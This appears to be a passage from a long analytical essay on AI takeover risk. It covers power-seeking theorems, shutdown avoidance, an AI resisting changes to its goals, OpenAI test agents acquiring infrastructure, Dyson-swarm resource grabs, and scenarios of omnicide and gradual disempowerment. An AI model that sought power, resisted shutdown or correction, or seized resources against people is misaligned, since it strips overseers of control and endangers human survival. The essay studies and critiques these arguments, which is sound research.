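The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something, but a toy example called the Bit Universe shows how it could take nearly everything. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent wants 1s. It can burn a digit, which destroys it for good and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If the agent gives no weight to the human region, and the other regions contain enough 0s, every optimal plan burns all the digits in the human region except possibly one. If the agent does give weight to that region, it still burns nearly every digit it doesn't set to 1. Both results are bad for people who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s.

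Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue, against critics who expect a powerful AI to trade with people, that it would do so only as long as trade gained it more than force. An AI could also take energy from both Earth and space, although some expect it to leave Earth alone because space has so much more. Sunlight delivers around 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land, and living matter holds around another 100 million joules per square metre. Anyone who expects the AI to leave this energy unused has to show that collecting it would take more resources than the energy is worth.

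These replies are persuasive only if the agent is strong enough to take what it wants, and the model assumes it is. The agent knows the result of every action and is not part of the world it acts on. It can deal with rivals only because it can predict what they will do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems aren't difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The inequality is the useful part, because it shows that the dispute is about how much the agent cares what happens to people.

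### Turner's theorem

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from an agent with a particular kind of goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead ask which actions would be best for an agent under most possible goals.

They worked with Markov decision processes, which resemble board games for one player. In each position, called a state, the player can take certain actions, and each action leads to a new state, either for certain or with fixed probabilities. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the player got there. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. A discount rate, γ, determines how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, the player cares only about the next step, and when γ is 1, it cares only about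 its average reward over an endless future.

The main theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, such as final states or loops where the player can stay forever. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping the labels on some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Then, if the discount factor γ is 1 and neither set overlaps with the remaining outcomes, most reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set rather than the smaller.

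"Most" here refers to the versions of a reward function that result from reshuffling which state gets which reward. For any reward function, at least as many of these versions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, with every version counted equally.

Models of this sort usually represent shutdown as a single state with no way out, while an agent that stays on can still reach many other outcomes, so the optimal policy for most reward functions avoids shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost gets one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of long-run outcomes. Staying alive would usually still be best if someone reshuffled the rewards without changing the rules.

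The proof requires a finite number of states, a player that always knows which state it is in, and a perfectly optimal policy. It also requires the symmetry between the two sets, which irregular randomness in the environment can break.

### An example with four outcomes

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. If it goes left, it reaches outcome A and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches a junction where it can choose between B, C and D, and then stays with its choice forever. A could be shutdown, and B, C and D could be three things the agent might do if it stays on.

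Suppose nobody knows what the agent wants. We can represent this by drawing the rewards for all four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties don't happen. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. The agent should go left only if A is the best, which has a probability of 1/4, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. With n outcomes on the right, that probability is n/(n + 1), or about 99.9% for a thousand outcomes.

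Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the average reward an optimal agent could go on to get from there, across all the goals it might have. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power of A is 1/2. The power of the junction is 3/4, because an optimal agent there can choose the highest of three such rewards, which is 3/4 on average.

These results change if the rewards are generated differently. In the table, rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 unless otherwise noted.

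| How the rewards come about | Chance that going right is optimal |
|---|---|
| All four independent, from the same distribution | 3/4 |
| B, C and D always have the same reward as one another | 1/2 |
| A between 0 and 1, the others between 0 and 1/2 | 3/8 |
| As in the first row, but going right costs the agent 1/4 | About 1/2 |
| A designer gives A a reward of 1 and the others 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the extra options add nothing, because B, C and D amount to a single alternative to A. Likewise, more money adds nothing for an agent with nothing left to buy. In the third row, there are more options on the right, but they tend to be worse. Their best reward averages 3/8 and has a 3/8 chance of beating A's.

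In the fourth row, going right carries a penalty. For a penalty c between 0 and 1, the chance is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4, which is almost exactly 1/2 when c is 1/4. The theorem leaves out penalties that the agent incurs only once, because a single penalty doesn't affect an average over an endless future. It applies to an infinitely patient agent, and an impatient one may have good reason not to accept the penalty.

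The last row could describe an AI whose designers reward it for shutting down. The theorem still holds, since there are four ways to place a single reward and three of them favour going right. But the designers didn't place it at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reshuffled versions are more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. They add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. This seems fair, but the theorem can't support it, because it is a claim about how well people design AI.

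### Whether an agent would pursue what is useful

Even a perfect agent may pass up power, because an agent that already knows which outcome it wants gains nothing from being able to reach others. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) repeats an example from Turner and colleagues with three final outcomes. One route leads to a state from which the agent can reach all three, and the other to a state from which it can reach only two, but more directly. The agent has more power in the first state (3/4 against 2/3), but when rewards are random, the second route is optimal two-thirds of the time.

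Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also argues, using everyday cases, that a resource can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't likely to try to become one, because the wealth isn't worth the time and the attempt might fail. An AI that wants only to fetch someone a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and hoard resources on the way. When people say that an AI "will be incentivised" to get something, they may mean that having it would help or that trying to get it would be rational, and the first is much easier to show.

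Gallow then assumes that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and works out which choices they would favour. In a single decision between two acts, the desires are equally likely to favour either one, even if one brings in resources. Over a series of decisions, the AI leans towards acts that give it more choices later, which agrees with the four-outcome example. In many decisions it also leans towards keeping its present desires. On a slightly stronger assumption about the random draw, it leans towards acts with more predictable results. Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or resources.

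A tendency to favour options that lead to more choices can even make an AI less likely to survive. Gallow imagines an AI that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of the possible plans begin with playing, so an AI with random desires probably plays.

Gallow also proves that when an AI with random desires chooses between n acts, each act has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen. If wiping out humanity is one of three acts, that minimum is 25%, but if it is one of 21, the minimum is about one in a million. The minimum depends so heavily on how someone lists the options that we can't learn much about a real AI from it.

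Treating an AI's desires as random is convenient, and Gallow grants for the sake of argument that it is also fair. Defenders of instrumental convergence can object that companies will build AIs to make profits, write software and discover drugs, and that money and computing power help with all of these. Realistic goals might therefore give an AI more reason to seek resources than random ones would. But realistic goals also tend to come with deadlines, budgets and rules, which reduce that reason.

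Gallow considers preserving one's desires the most plausible of the convergent goals on Bostrom's list, but Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a rational AI might let people correct it.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means to "promote" a goal. On one account, something promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, and on another it has to fit the goal in the right way. Sharadin argues that neither account can support the dangerous kind of convergence. At the least, the probabilistic account needs a baseline for comparison. An hour spent earning money may improve a chess robot's chances in next week's match compared with an idle hour, but reduce them compared with an hour of practice.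 Sharadin's objection seems to affect Bostrom's wording more than the theorems of Turner and colleagues and of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Those theorems compare complete plans to find the best one, so they don't rely on the idea of promotion, but they therefore cover only perfect planners.

Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They describe a state with an astronomical number of actions, two of which lead to outcomes that the agent can't reach in any other way. A perfect agent has more power there than in a simpler state nearby, but a real one would almost certainly never find those two actions. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over to real systems but left showing this to future work. To apply the theorem to a trained system, someone would have to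 know which goals training tends to produce and how consistently the system pursues them, and counting reshuffled rewards doesn't provide this information.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that if a perfect maximiser would find some way to strip a region of its resources, a powerful system that only approximates one would very probably do the same if it could work out how. They concede that their model can't show when a limited agent would start to behave like this.

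### Whether it would do so at ruinous cost

An AI that seeks resources isn't necessarily dangerous, since companies and universities seek them all the time. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, these values correspond to a large Δ.

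The theorems don't establish this stronger claim, as Thorstad argues in the 2026 paper and in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Turner and colleagues themselves say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power tend to disempower others. The four-outcome example illustrates the difficulty, since it includes nobody else who could lose when the agent gains.

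Defenders usually fill this gap by appealing to misalignment. They reason that a misaligned AI won't share the scruples that keep people from robbing banks. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. A catastrophe requires an AI that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or one that values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs everything people would lose.

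Thorstad doubts that training would produce such an AI. In one experiment by other researchers, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. But that agent was very simple, and modern language models understand much more about what people want. Thorstad told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, saying that its goal would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

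This is some evidence against the idea that an AI would follow instructions so literally that it caused a disaster. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do when it had much to gain, because a system can describe the right action without being inclined to take it. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for an AI that understands human values perfectly and gives them no weight. Behaviour is a better test than answers to hypothetical questions. In 2026, a large group of OpenAI's test agents worked to get themselves better internet infrastructure, partly because it might be generally useful.

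Defenders have two further replies that seem stronger. One is that an AI's scruples have to outweigh its possible gains, and those gains grow with its abilities. A weak AI can achieve little by overruling people, so even a mild concern for them may restrain it. If the AI becomes much more capable, U − u can rise above Δ without any change in its goals. Bostrom gives the example of an AI that calculates digits of pi. It cooperates with people while that is the best way to get more digits, but would stop as soon as it expected to get more by destroying humanity. An AI that would never accept human disempowerment for any gain has no such threshold, but its designers would need some way to know that they had built such an AI.

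The other reply is that the danger doesn't require a wide range of agents to seek power. Carlsmith's argument, for example, requires only that some deployed systems do. This claim about motives is easier to defend, but it makes it harder to show that a takeover would succeed, because a few rogue systems would have to overcome people and any AIs still on the people's side.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that designers can avoid the problem either by giving a powerful agent goals that properly reflect what people want for the places where they live, or by not building agents that maximise anything. One old proposal for the second approach is an agent that accepts any good enough plan instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe by itself, because building a second, more ruthless AI to do the job might count as good enough.

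## Resources beyond Earth: what the physics allows

AI takeover scenarios often end in space because nearly all the energy and matter that an AI could reach lies off Earth. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly 19 trillion times as much power as humanity uses. *On Eating the Sun*, an essay on the Sun as raw material for computers, points out that the Sun also contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. In a talk reported in TelecomTV's *Moonshot*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted that AIs would notice this and expand to where the resources are.

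Companies already use a modest version of the argument. When Elon Musk merged the rocket company SpaceX with the AI company xAI in early 2026, he said that even a millionth of the Sun's energy was over a million times what civilisation now uses, and that AI would therefore have to move into space to keep growing (Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's companies plan to build AI data centres, in space*).

### From one square kilometre of panels to other galaxies

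In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated how quickly a civilisation could go from a small base on Mercury to launching probes at every galaxy it could ever reach. They were writing about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, and AI appears mainly as one of the tools. They assumed that people will eventually be able to reproduce anything that happens in nature, including self-copying and intelligence, and to automate any task that a person can perform.

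The plan starts with a replicator, a machine that builds copies of itself from the material around it. An acorn does something similar. It weighs about a gram and uses sunlight and soil to grow into a tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settled on a replicator of 30 grams, including its AI. Their upper limit was a 1980 design by Robert Freitas, which weighed 500 tonnes and needed 500 years to copy itself.

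The next step is to take Mercury apart and turn it into a Dyson swarm, a huge number of separate solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, a tenth of this energy lifts material into space, half the material is suitable for collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and put in place.

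These assumptions produce very fast growth. At Mercury's distance, a square kilometre receives about 9 billion watts of sunlight, so the first panels supply about 3 billion. A tenth of that power can lift 33 kilograms of material a second off Mercury, at 9 million joules per kilogram. In five years this provides enough material for roughly 670 square kilometres of new collectors, each of which can power more mining. After six such rounds, or 30 years, the collectors could surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's simulation, the process takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of Mercury is mined in the last four years.

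The swarm then powers electromagnetic guns that fire the probes, so the probes need to carry fuel only for slowing down. Two probes go to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, to allow for collisions with dust. The launch times below assume that the swarm's whole output goes into the project.

| How the probe slows down | Probe mass | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time with 30-gram replicators | Launch time with 500-tonne replicators |
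|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| No rocket, for the most distant galaxies | 1 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours in the title refer to the fusion probes. The last column shows how much the results depend on a guess about the replicator's size, although even 11,400 years is short by astronomical standards.

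### Known physics and machines nobody has built

The energy calculations rest on known physics. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, which the Sun emits in about 79 minutes. Collectors can orbit a star, and fission and fusion release known amounts of energy. But nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, mined another planet, fired anything at half the speed of light, or made a device that still works after a journey of billions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that it is much easier to show that a design is compatible with physics than that anyone could plausibly build it.

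The 31-year estimate is not very sensitive to the efficiency figures. If each five-year round produced a hundred times less, the swarm would still take only about a century, because the growth is exponential. But the calculation assumes that energy is the main limit and that mines, factories and launchers also multiply several hundredfold every five years. If the machines needed even one part they couldn't make, the swarm could grow only as fast as someone supplied that part.

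Present space technology is far from Armstrong and Sandberg's starting point. The largest power source in space is the International Space Station, whose panels produce about 100 kilowatts, according to KIOS's *Big tech's next move is to put data centers in space* (2026). Armstrong and Sandberg's first square kilometre would supply about 30,000 times as much. In July 2026, a cost model described in TechTarget's *When orbital AI data centers become business reality* estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre would cost $51.1 billion over five years in orbit, compared with $15.9 billion on the ground. Google researchers calculated that orbital power could compete with power on Earth if launch prices fell to $200 per kilogram, which they considered plausible by the mid-2030s. Cheaper launches would make orbital computing practical, but the self-copying factory would still have to be developed.

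Other estimates of how long a swarm would take to build differ widely. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021) proposes simple mirrors and gives a construction time of roughly fifty years. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) puts it at much more than a thousand years. It starts from the physicist Freeman Dyson's original proposal to take apart a planet the size of Jupiter, which alone would require as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. Using Mercury instead would avoid most of this energy use, but how fast machines could do the work would still be unknown.

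A finished swarm would also need steering for as long as it existed. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) calculated how long a swarm would last if its guidance failed and its orbits became random. The time before a typical collector is hit is roughly the orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers, so a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would destroy itself within about a year. Fragments from the first collisions would speed up the destruction. Armstrong and Sandberg had noted the need for coordination but didn't consider it a major difficulty. An AI able to build the swarm could presumably steer it.

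Armstrong and Sandberg thought the weakest assumptions in their design were about rocket efficiency and the amount of dust between galaxies. At 99% of light speed, they expected to need about 31 probes for one to reach the most distant galaxies. This number grows exponentially with the density of dangerous dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. These doubts are serious for colonising the universe, but they hardly affect people on Earth, who would be in danger as soon as the swarm blocked their sunlight.

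### The price of Earth's sunlight

Sunlight spreads out in all directions, and by the time it reaches Earth it covers a sphere whose radius d is the distance from the Sun, about 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres. Earth blocks a disc of radius r, about 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. Its share of the light is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. Multiplied by the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, this gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

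Optimists infer that an AI with access to space would have little reason to take Earth from us. In *The Limits to AIs*, Bardi expects humans and AIs to compete for land only temporarily, because AIs will find much better energy sources in space and may leave most of the Earth to people. If an AI would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy by leaving Earth alone, it seems odd for it to bother destroying the planet.

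Yudkowsky answered in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, and $77.18 is the same fraction of that fortune as the fraction of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. Arnault could easily afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it. Similarly, an AI that leaves a gap in its swarm to keep Earth lit has slightly less energy for everything else it wants. It would accept this loss only if it cared about something on Earth or got something in return.

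This seems right as a reply to the argument from size alone, and it agrees with Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem about an indifferent agent. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, a small fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth.

To keep its sunlight by trading with the AI, humanity would have to produce something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with the same energy. The economic principle of comparative advantage is that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky argues that this principle assumes both countries will continue to exist. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work wasn't always worth the cost of their hay.

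Yudkowsky also argues that at least one AI would go after all the sunlight. He says that if a company built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. Armstrong and Sandberg similarly argue that an alien civilisation stays at home only if every group within it either wants to stay or can't leave. Yudkowsky's argument assumes that new AIs keep appearing and that nobody can stop the ambitious ones.

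Leaving Earth its natural sunlight would take at least 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output, and the actual share depends on the swarm's design. Because the Sun appears as a disc in our sky, a swarm at Mercury's distance would need a gap about 850,000 kilometres wide to leave all of it visible. That is about 14 millionths of the swarm, though a second layer of collectors further out could catch the light that missed Earth. A full swarm would also send Earth about as much infrared as Earth now gets sunlight, because all the energy the swarm uses eventually becomes heat. This would add to the light coming through the gap, so the AI would have to direct its heat elsewhere.

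Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar panels around the Sun only if the sphere lay outside Earth's orbit. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could collect 4% of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 °C. It is therefore physically possible for life on Earth to coexist with such a structure, but only if its builders design it to allow this.

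### Whether a little concern would be enough

If an AI would give up so little by sparing Earth, even very slight concern for people might be enough to make it do so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has defended this view in a long exchange with Yudkowsky and Soares. The LessWrong discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* summarises his position as the claim that AI will plausibly be at least somewhat nice to humans, much as humans are somewhat nice to animals.

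Christiano argues from humans, the one example we have, who spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things like endangered species and old buildings. A trillionth of the world economy is only about $100 a year. Training shapes AIs to imitate people and treat them well, which seems at least as likely as evolution to produce a little kindness. Christiano did not find this very reassuring, and still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

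In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI is unlikely to care about us "even a small amount". Soares has also argued that most of the many ways to care slightly about something like humans don't lead to people living lives they would choose. For example, an AI might prefer to replace us with an improved version.

How slight the concern could be depends on what the AI would be preserving:

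- An AI that valued an unchanged Earth at a billionth of everything else it wanted would give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion to keep it, and one that valued it at a trillionth would not.
- A trillionth of the Sun's output is still 380 trillion watts, about 19 times what humanity uses today. An AI with a budget that small couldn't leave us our sunlight, but it could keep everyone alive in artificial habitats.

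Greenblatt makes a similar distinction in Redwood Research's notes, where preserving Earth would require an AI to give up more than keeping people alive in shelters would, and running copies of their minds on computers would require the least. An AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and still save them, though whether that counts as sparing humanity depends on what people want preserved.

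The AI might also have outside reasons to keep people alive. It could expect to meet aliens who care about species like ours and would reward it for our survival, or it could suspect that it is in a simulation where someone is testing how it treats its creators. Greenblatt takes these possibilities seriously but notes that they matter only if the AI cares about the reward. Counting both kinds of reason, Greenblatt estimates an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive. If it does, he sees about a 20% chance that the motivation fails to protect most people from the AIs' industrial expansion. Together, these estimates give roughly a 70% chance that a small motivation exists and is enough to protect most people. Both estimates are personal guesses about the AI's motives, which can't be inferred from the solar arithmetic.

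### Earth's resources come first

The comparison between Earth and the Sun leaves out the order of events. An AI would have to build its first factories, power stations and rockets on Earth, using the same land, metals and energy that people use, and it may do the harm before it has any collectors in space.

One danger from rapid growth on Earth is waste heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used a simple climate model in which the rise in temperature, as a fraction of the starting temperature T₀, is

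ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / (1 − A)S)^(1/4) − 1

Here Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere, and A is the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects. Today Q is about 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible compared with the greenhouse effect. Balbi and Lingam found that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about a thousand years if its energy use grew 1% a year.

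An AI economy might grow much faster. In their formula, a little over nine doublings of today's waste heat would warm Earth by about 7 °C, and between twelve and thirteen would warm it by more than 50 °C. If energy use doubled every year, roughly the growth rate of the robot factories in *AI 2027*, warming would pass 50 °C in about 13 years. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because Earth would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway. But the sunlight reaching Earth is only about 8,500 times present energy use, so growth at that pace would use it all in about 13 years too.

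Heat therefore gives an AI a reason to move its industry into space, but it might not do so before Earth became too hot for people and crops, since machines may tolerate higher temperatures. In the ending of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI boils the oceans by using them as coolant. They explain in *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* that the technologies in that chapter are speculative but are their best guess at what physics allows.

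An AI could avoid this harm by growing more slowly, and a patient AI would lose very little from the delay. Greenblatt guesses that keeping people alive would slow the expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. In Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the fastest probes could reach galaxies about 13 billion light years away. Leaving a year later would shorten that range by about one light year, so the AI would lose roughly 2 parts in 10 billion of the space it could reach. That is about half the fraction of the Sun's light that falls on Earth.

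The delay matters much more if the AI is impatient or has rivals. If an AI's industry doubles every year, waiting a month leaves it about 6% smaller than a competitor that didn't wait, which could decide a war between them. A participant in the same LessWrong discussion argued that tiny amounts of concern for humans are especially likely to wear away under this kind of competition, at least until AIs learn to coordinate. If they could agree to limit their growth on Earth, each would give up very little.

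In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that people would die passively as industry expanded around them. He thinks they would fight back unless the AIs had disempowered everyone almost instantly, so he expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If he is right, the sunlight an AI would give up by sparing people may matter less to it than the risk of leaving opponents alive, which depends on how much of a threat people still are when the expansion begins.

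## Could AI kill everyone, on purpose or by accident?

An AI that saw people as a threat might set out to kill them all. But many arguments about extinction concern deaths that nobody intends. An AI might pursue some other goal so effectively that everyone dies as a side effect. A system might malfunction, or automated weapons might escalate a conflict that nobody wanted. Or companies, governments and consumers might make millions of separate decisions that each seem sensible but together leave people without food.

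Giving an AI the right goals would stop it from killing people as a side effect, but it might not prevent extinction in an economy where every machine does exactly what its owner asks.

### Paperclips

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) introduced the best-known example of a lethal side effect, an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. In the original version, the AI does this because a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake in designing its goals. It resists any attempt to change its goal, and after converting the Earth, it moves on to more and more of space.

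Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once said that a malicious machine was less probable than an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes us out while trying to do something else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the passage.

The paperclip example assumes a very powerful AI. If a factory's software started turning nearby houses into paperclips, someone would switch it off. Bostrom thought the first superintelligence might well be able to stop anyone who interfered. He also pictured programmers choosing its top goal directly. Companies now train their systems instead, so the worry today is that training will produce a goal nobody chose.

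Bostrom recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care and a friendly top goal, because it could protect people from other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons. He also mentioned a less obvious failure, in which the AI creates a world that looks desirable today but has permanently lost something essential to human life.

Calling the deaths a "side effect" can obscure that some of them might be intentional. An AI that cared only about paperclips might kill some people by changing their environment, but it might deliberately kill others as a means of preventing them from stopping it.

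### Malfunctions and automated wars

AI wouldn't need to be superintelligent to cause a deadly accident. In the magazine Noema in 2023, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers called extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely. But they accept that AI could accidentally kill many people, perhaps millions, if someone built it into an automated nuclear strike system, for instance, and it behaved unexpectedly. They think a flawed and fairly stupid system is more likely to do this than a brilliant one. The doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, for example, only checks whether certain conditions hold and then sets off its bombs.

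Escalation can happen even when every machine works as designed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which countries rely on fleets of drones, programmed with "red lines", to defend their borders. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones counterattack automatically, and the counterattack crosses another line. Leaders who want to stop find it difficult, and backing down makes them look weak to their voters. The drones keep fighting even as the populations they defend die out.

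These dangers are the easiest to connect to existing technology, but they are a poor explanation for how everyone could die. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that dependence on shared AI models could make many institutions fail at once. But a malfunction has no goal of killing everyone, so the deaths of any survivors would need a further cause.

### Who, if anyone, means to kill

Critch, an AI researcher, and Tsimerman, a mathematician, wrote their taxonomy to answer "But how?" They use the word *omnicide* for an event that kills all or almost all humans, so some people may survive. They first ask whether the killing was intended and, if so, by whom. This gives five categories, each illustrated with a story.

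| Who intends to kill | Story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over the economy and politics, and people starve |
| States | Automated defences escalate into a world war |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight governments, and one of them releases a deadly disease in desperation |
| Individuals | Terrorists use simulated worlds to rehearse a global attack |
| AI | An AI seizes the internet, wins a war with the help of human allies, and later uses the remaining people as raw material |

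An event that fits several categories goes into the first one it matches, so the categories don't overlap. They also cover every possible case, because either someone intended to kill or nobody did. This is true by logic alone, so it isn't evidence of how likely any of the stories is.

Critch and Tsimerman apply the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who means to kill one person and kills many others in the process is still a murderer. They therefore count extinction in the drone war as intentional, although no government in the war wants humanity to die out. It would be unintended if that term means extinction that nobody aims at. People who disagree about whether AI could kill everyone "by accident" may just be classifying the same event differently.

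### An economy that stops feeding people

In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional story, no one wants to kill people, and many accept the harm as an unavoidable result of industrial progress. It has six steps:

1. *Correspondence.* By 2026, many industries use language models for business messages and customer service. Callers who reach a human get annoyed and ask for a machine.
2. *Robots.* From 2027, humanoid robots do laundry, accounts and deliveries. Middle-class professionals increasingly need one to keep up, and robots make up perhaps 2% of the humanoid figures in big cities.
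3. *Rights.* Many people come to see their robots as friends. By 2028 or 2029 there are widespread debates about whether robots are conscious, and more and more places give some of them legal rights. Politicians promise to follow their AI advisers, and in some countries AIs eventually hold office themselves.
4. *Work and votes.* In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do nearly all valuable work, buy most of what the economy produces, and outnumber humans as voters.
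5. *Food.* Solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than farming. Food runs short, and in some regions pollution that is harmless to machines rises to levels that are toxic to people.
6. *Death.* People protest, but they have little money and few votes. Machines kill the violent protesters "as pests". Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining humans starve or die of other side effects.

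The timetable is very fast, but the argument would be much the same if events took fifty years. The politics are a weaker point, because people would have to give robots votes, keep doing so as robots multiply, and never reserve enough land to feed themselves. The last step also includes deliberate killing, so even this scenario is only partly accidental.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on robot voters. It starts from the premise that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well at present. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also have to meet people's needs to some extent because they can't run without human participation. In the United States, workers' pay has made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers do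 about 70% of the spending. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers and police, who could refuse an order.

If AI does this work instead, governments and businesses lose a reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue. These states rely less on taxes and tend to be less answerable to their citizens.

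The takeover in *AI 2027* depends on an AI with hidden goals, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect society to drift away from human interests even if each AI system follows its instructions. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to one that doesn't. Software is also easy to copy and isn't subject to many of the taxes and rules that apply to employees. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes it more likely that AI will take them.

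Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, traces a path from lost jobs to people who can't afford to survive, and concludes that much of the prevention would involve meeting people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that these payments would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them. The companies paying the tax could also use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

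### From losing influence to losing food

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, the only one of the two that threatens survival, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because businesses stop maintaining the supply chains that people rely on.

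Growth alone doesn't determine which of these happens. Suppose the economy grows 1,000-fold while the human share of income falls from 100% to 1%. People as a group are then ten times richer. Their money buys far more of anything that machines can make in greater quantities, but the amount of land on Earth stays the same. If total rent remains a constant fraction of the economy, the price of land rises 1,000-fold, and the land people can afford falls to

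10 / 1,000 = 1%

of what they could afford before. Present farming methods couldn't feed everyone on that, although very cheap energy might make it possible to produce food without much land.

The outcome in this example also depends heavily on who owns the land. If people still owned it, they would receive the rising rents, and their share of income wouldn't fall to 1% unless rents were a tiny part of the economy. The danger therefore arises only if most people own no land, or sell or lose what they have, in which case landowners might do very well while everyone else went hungry.

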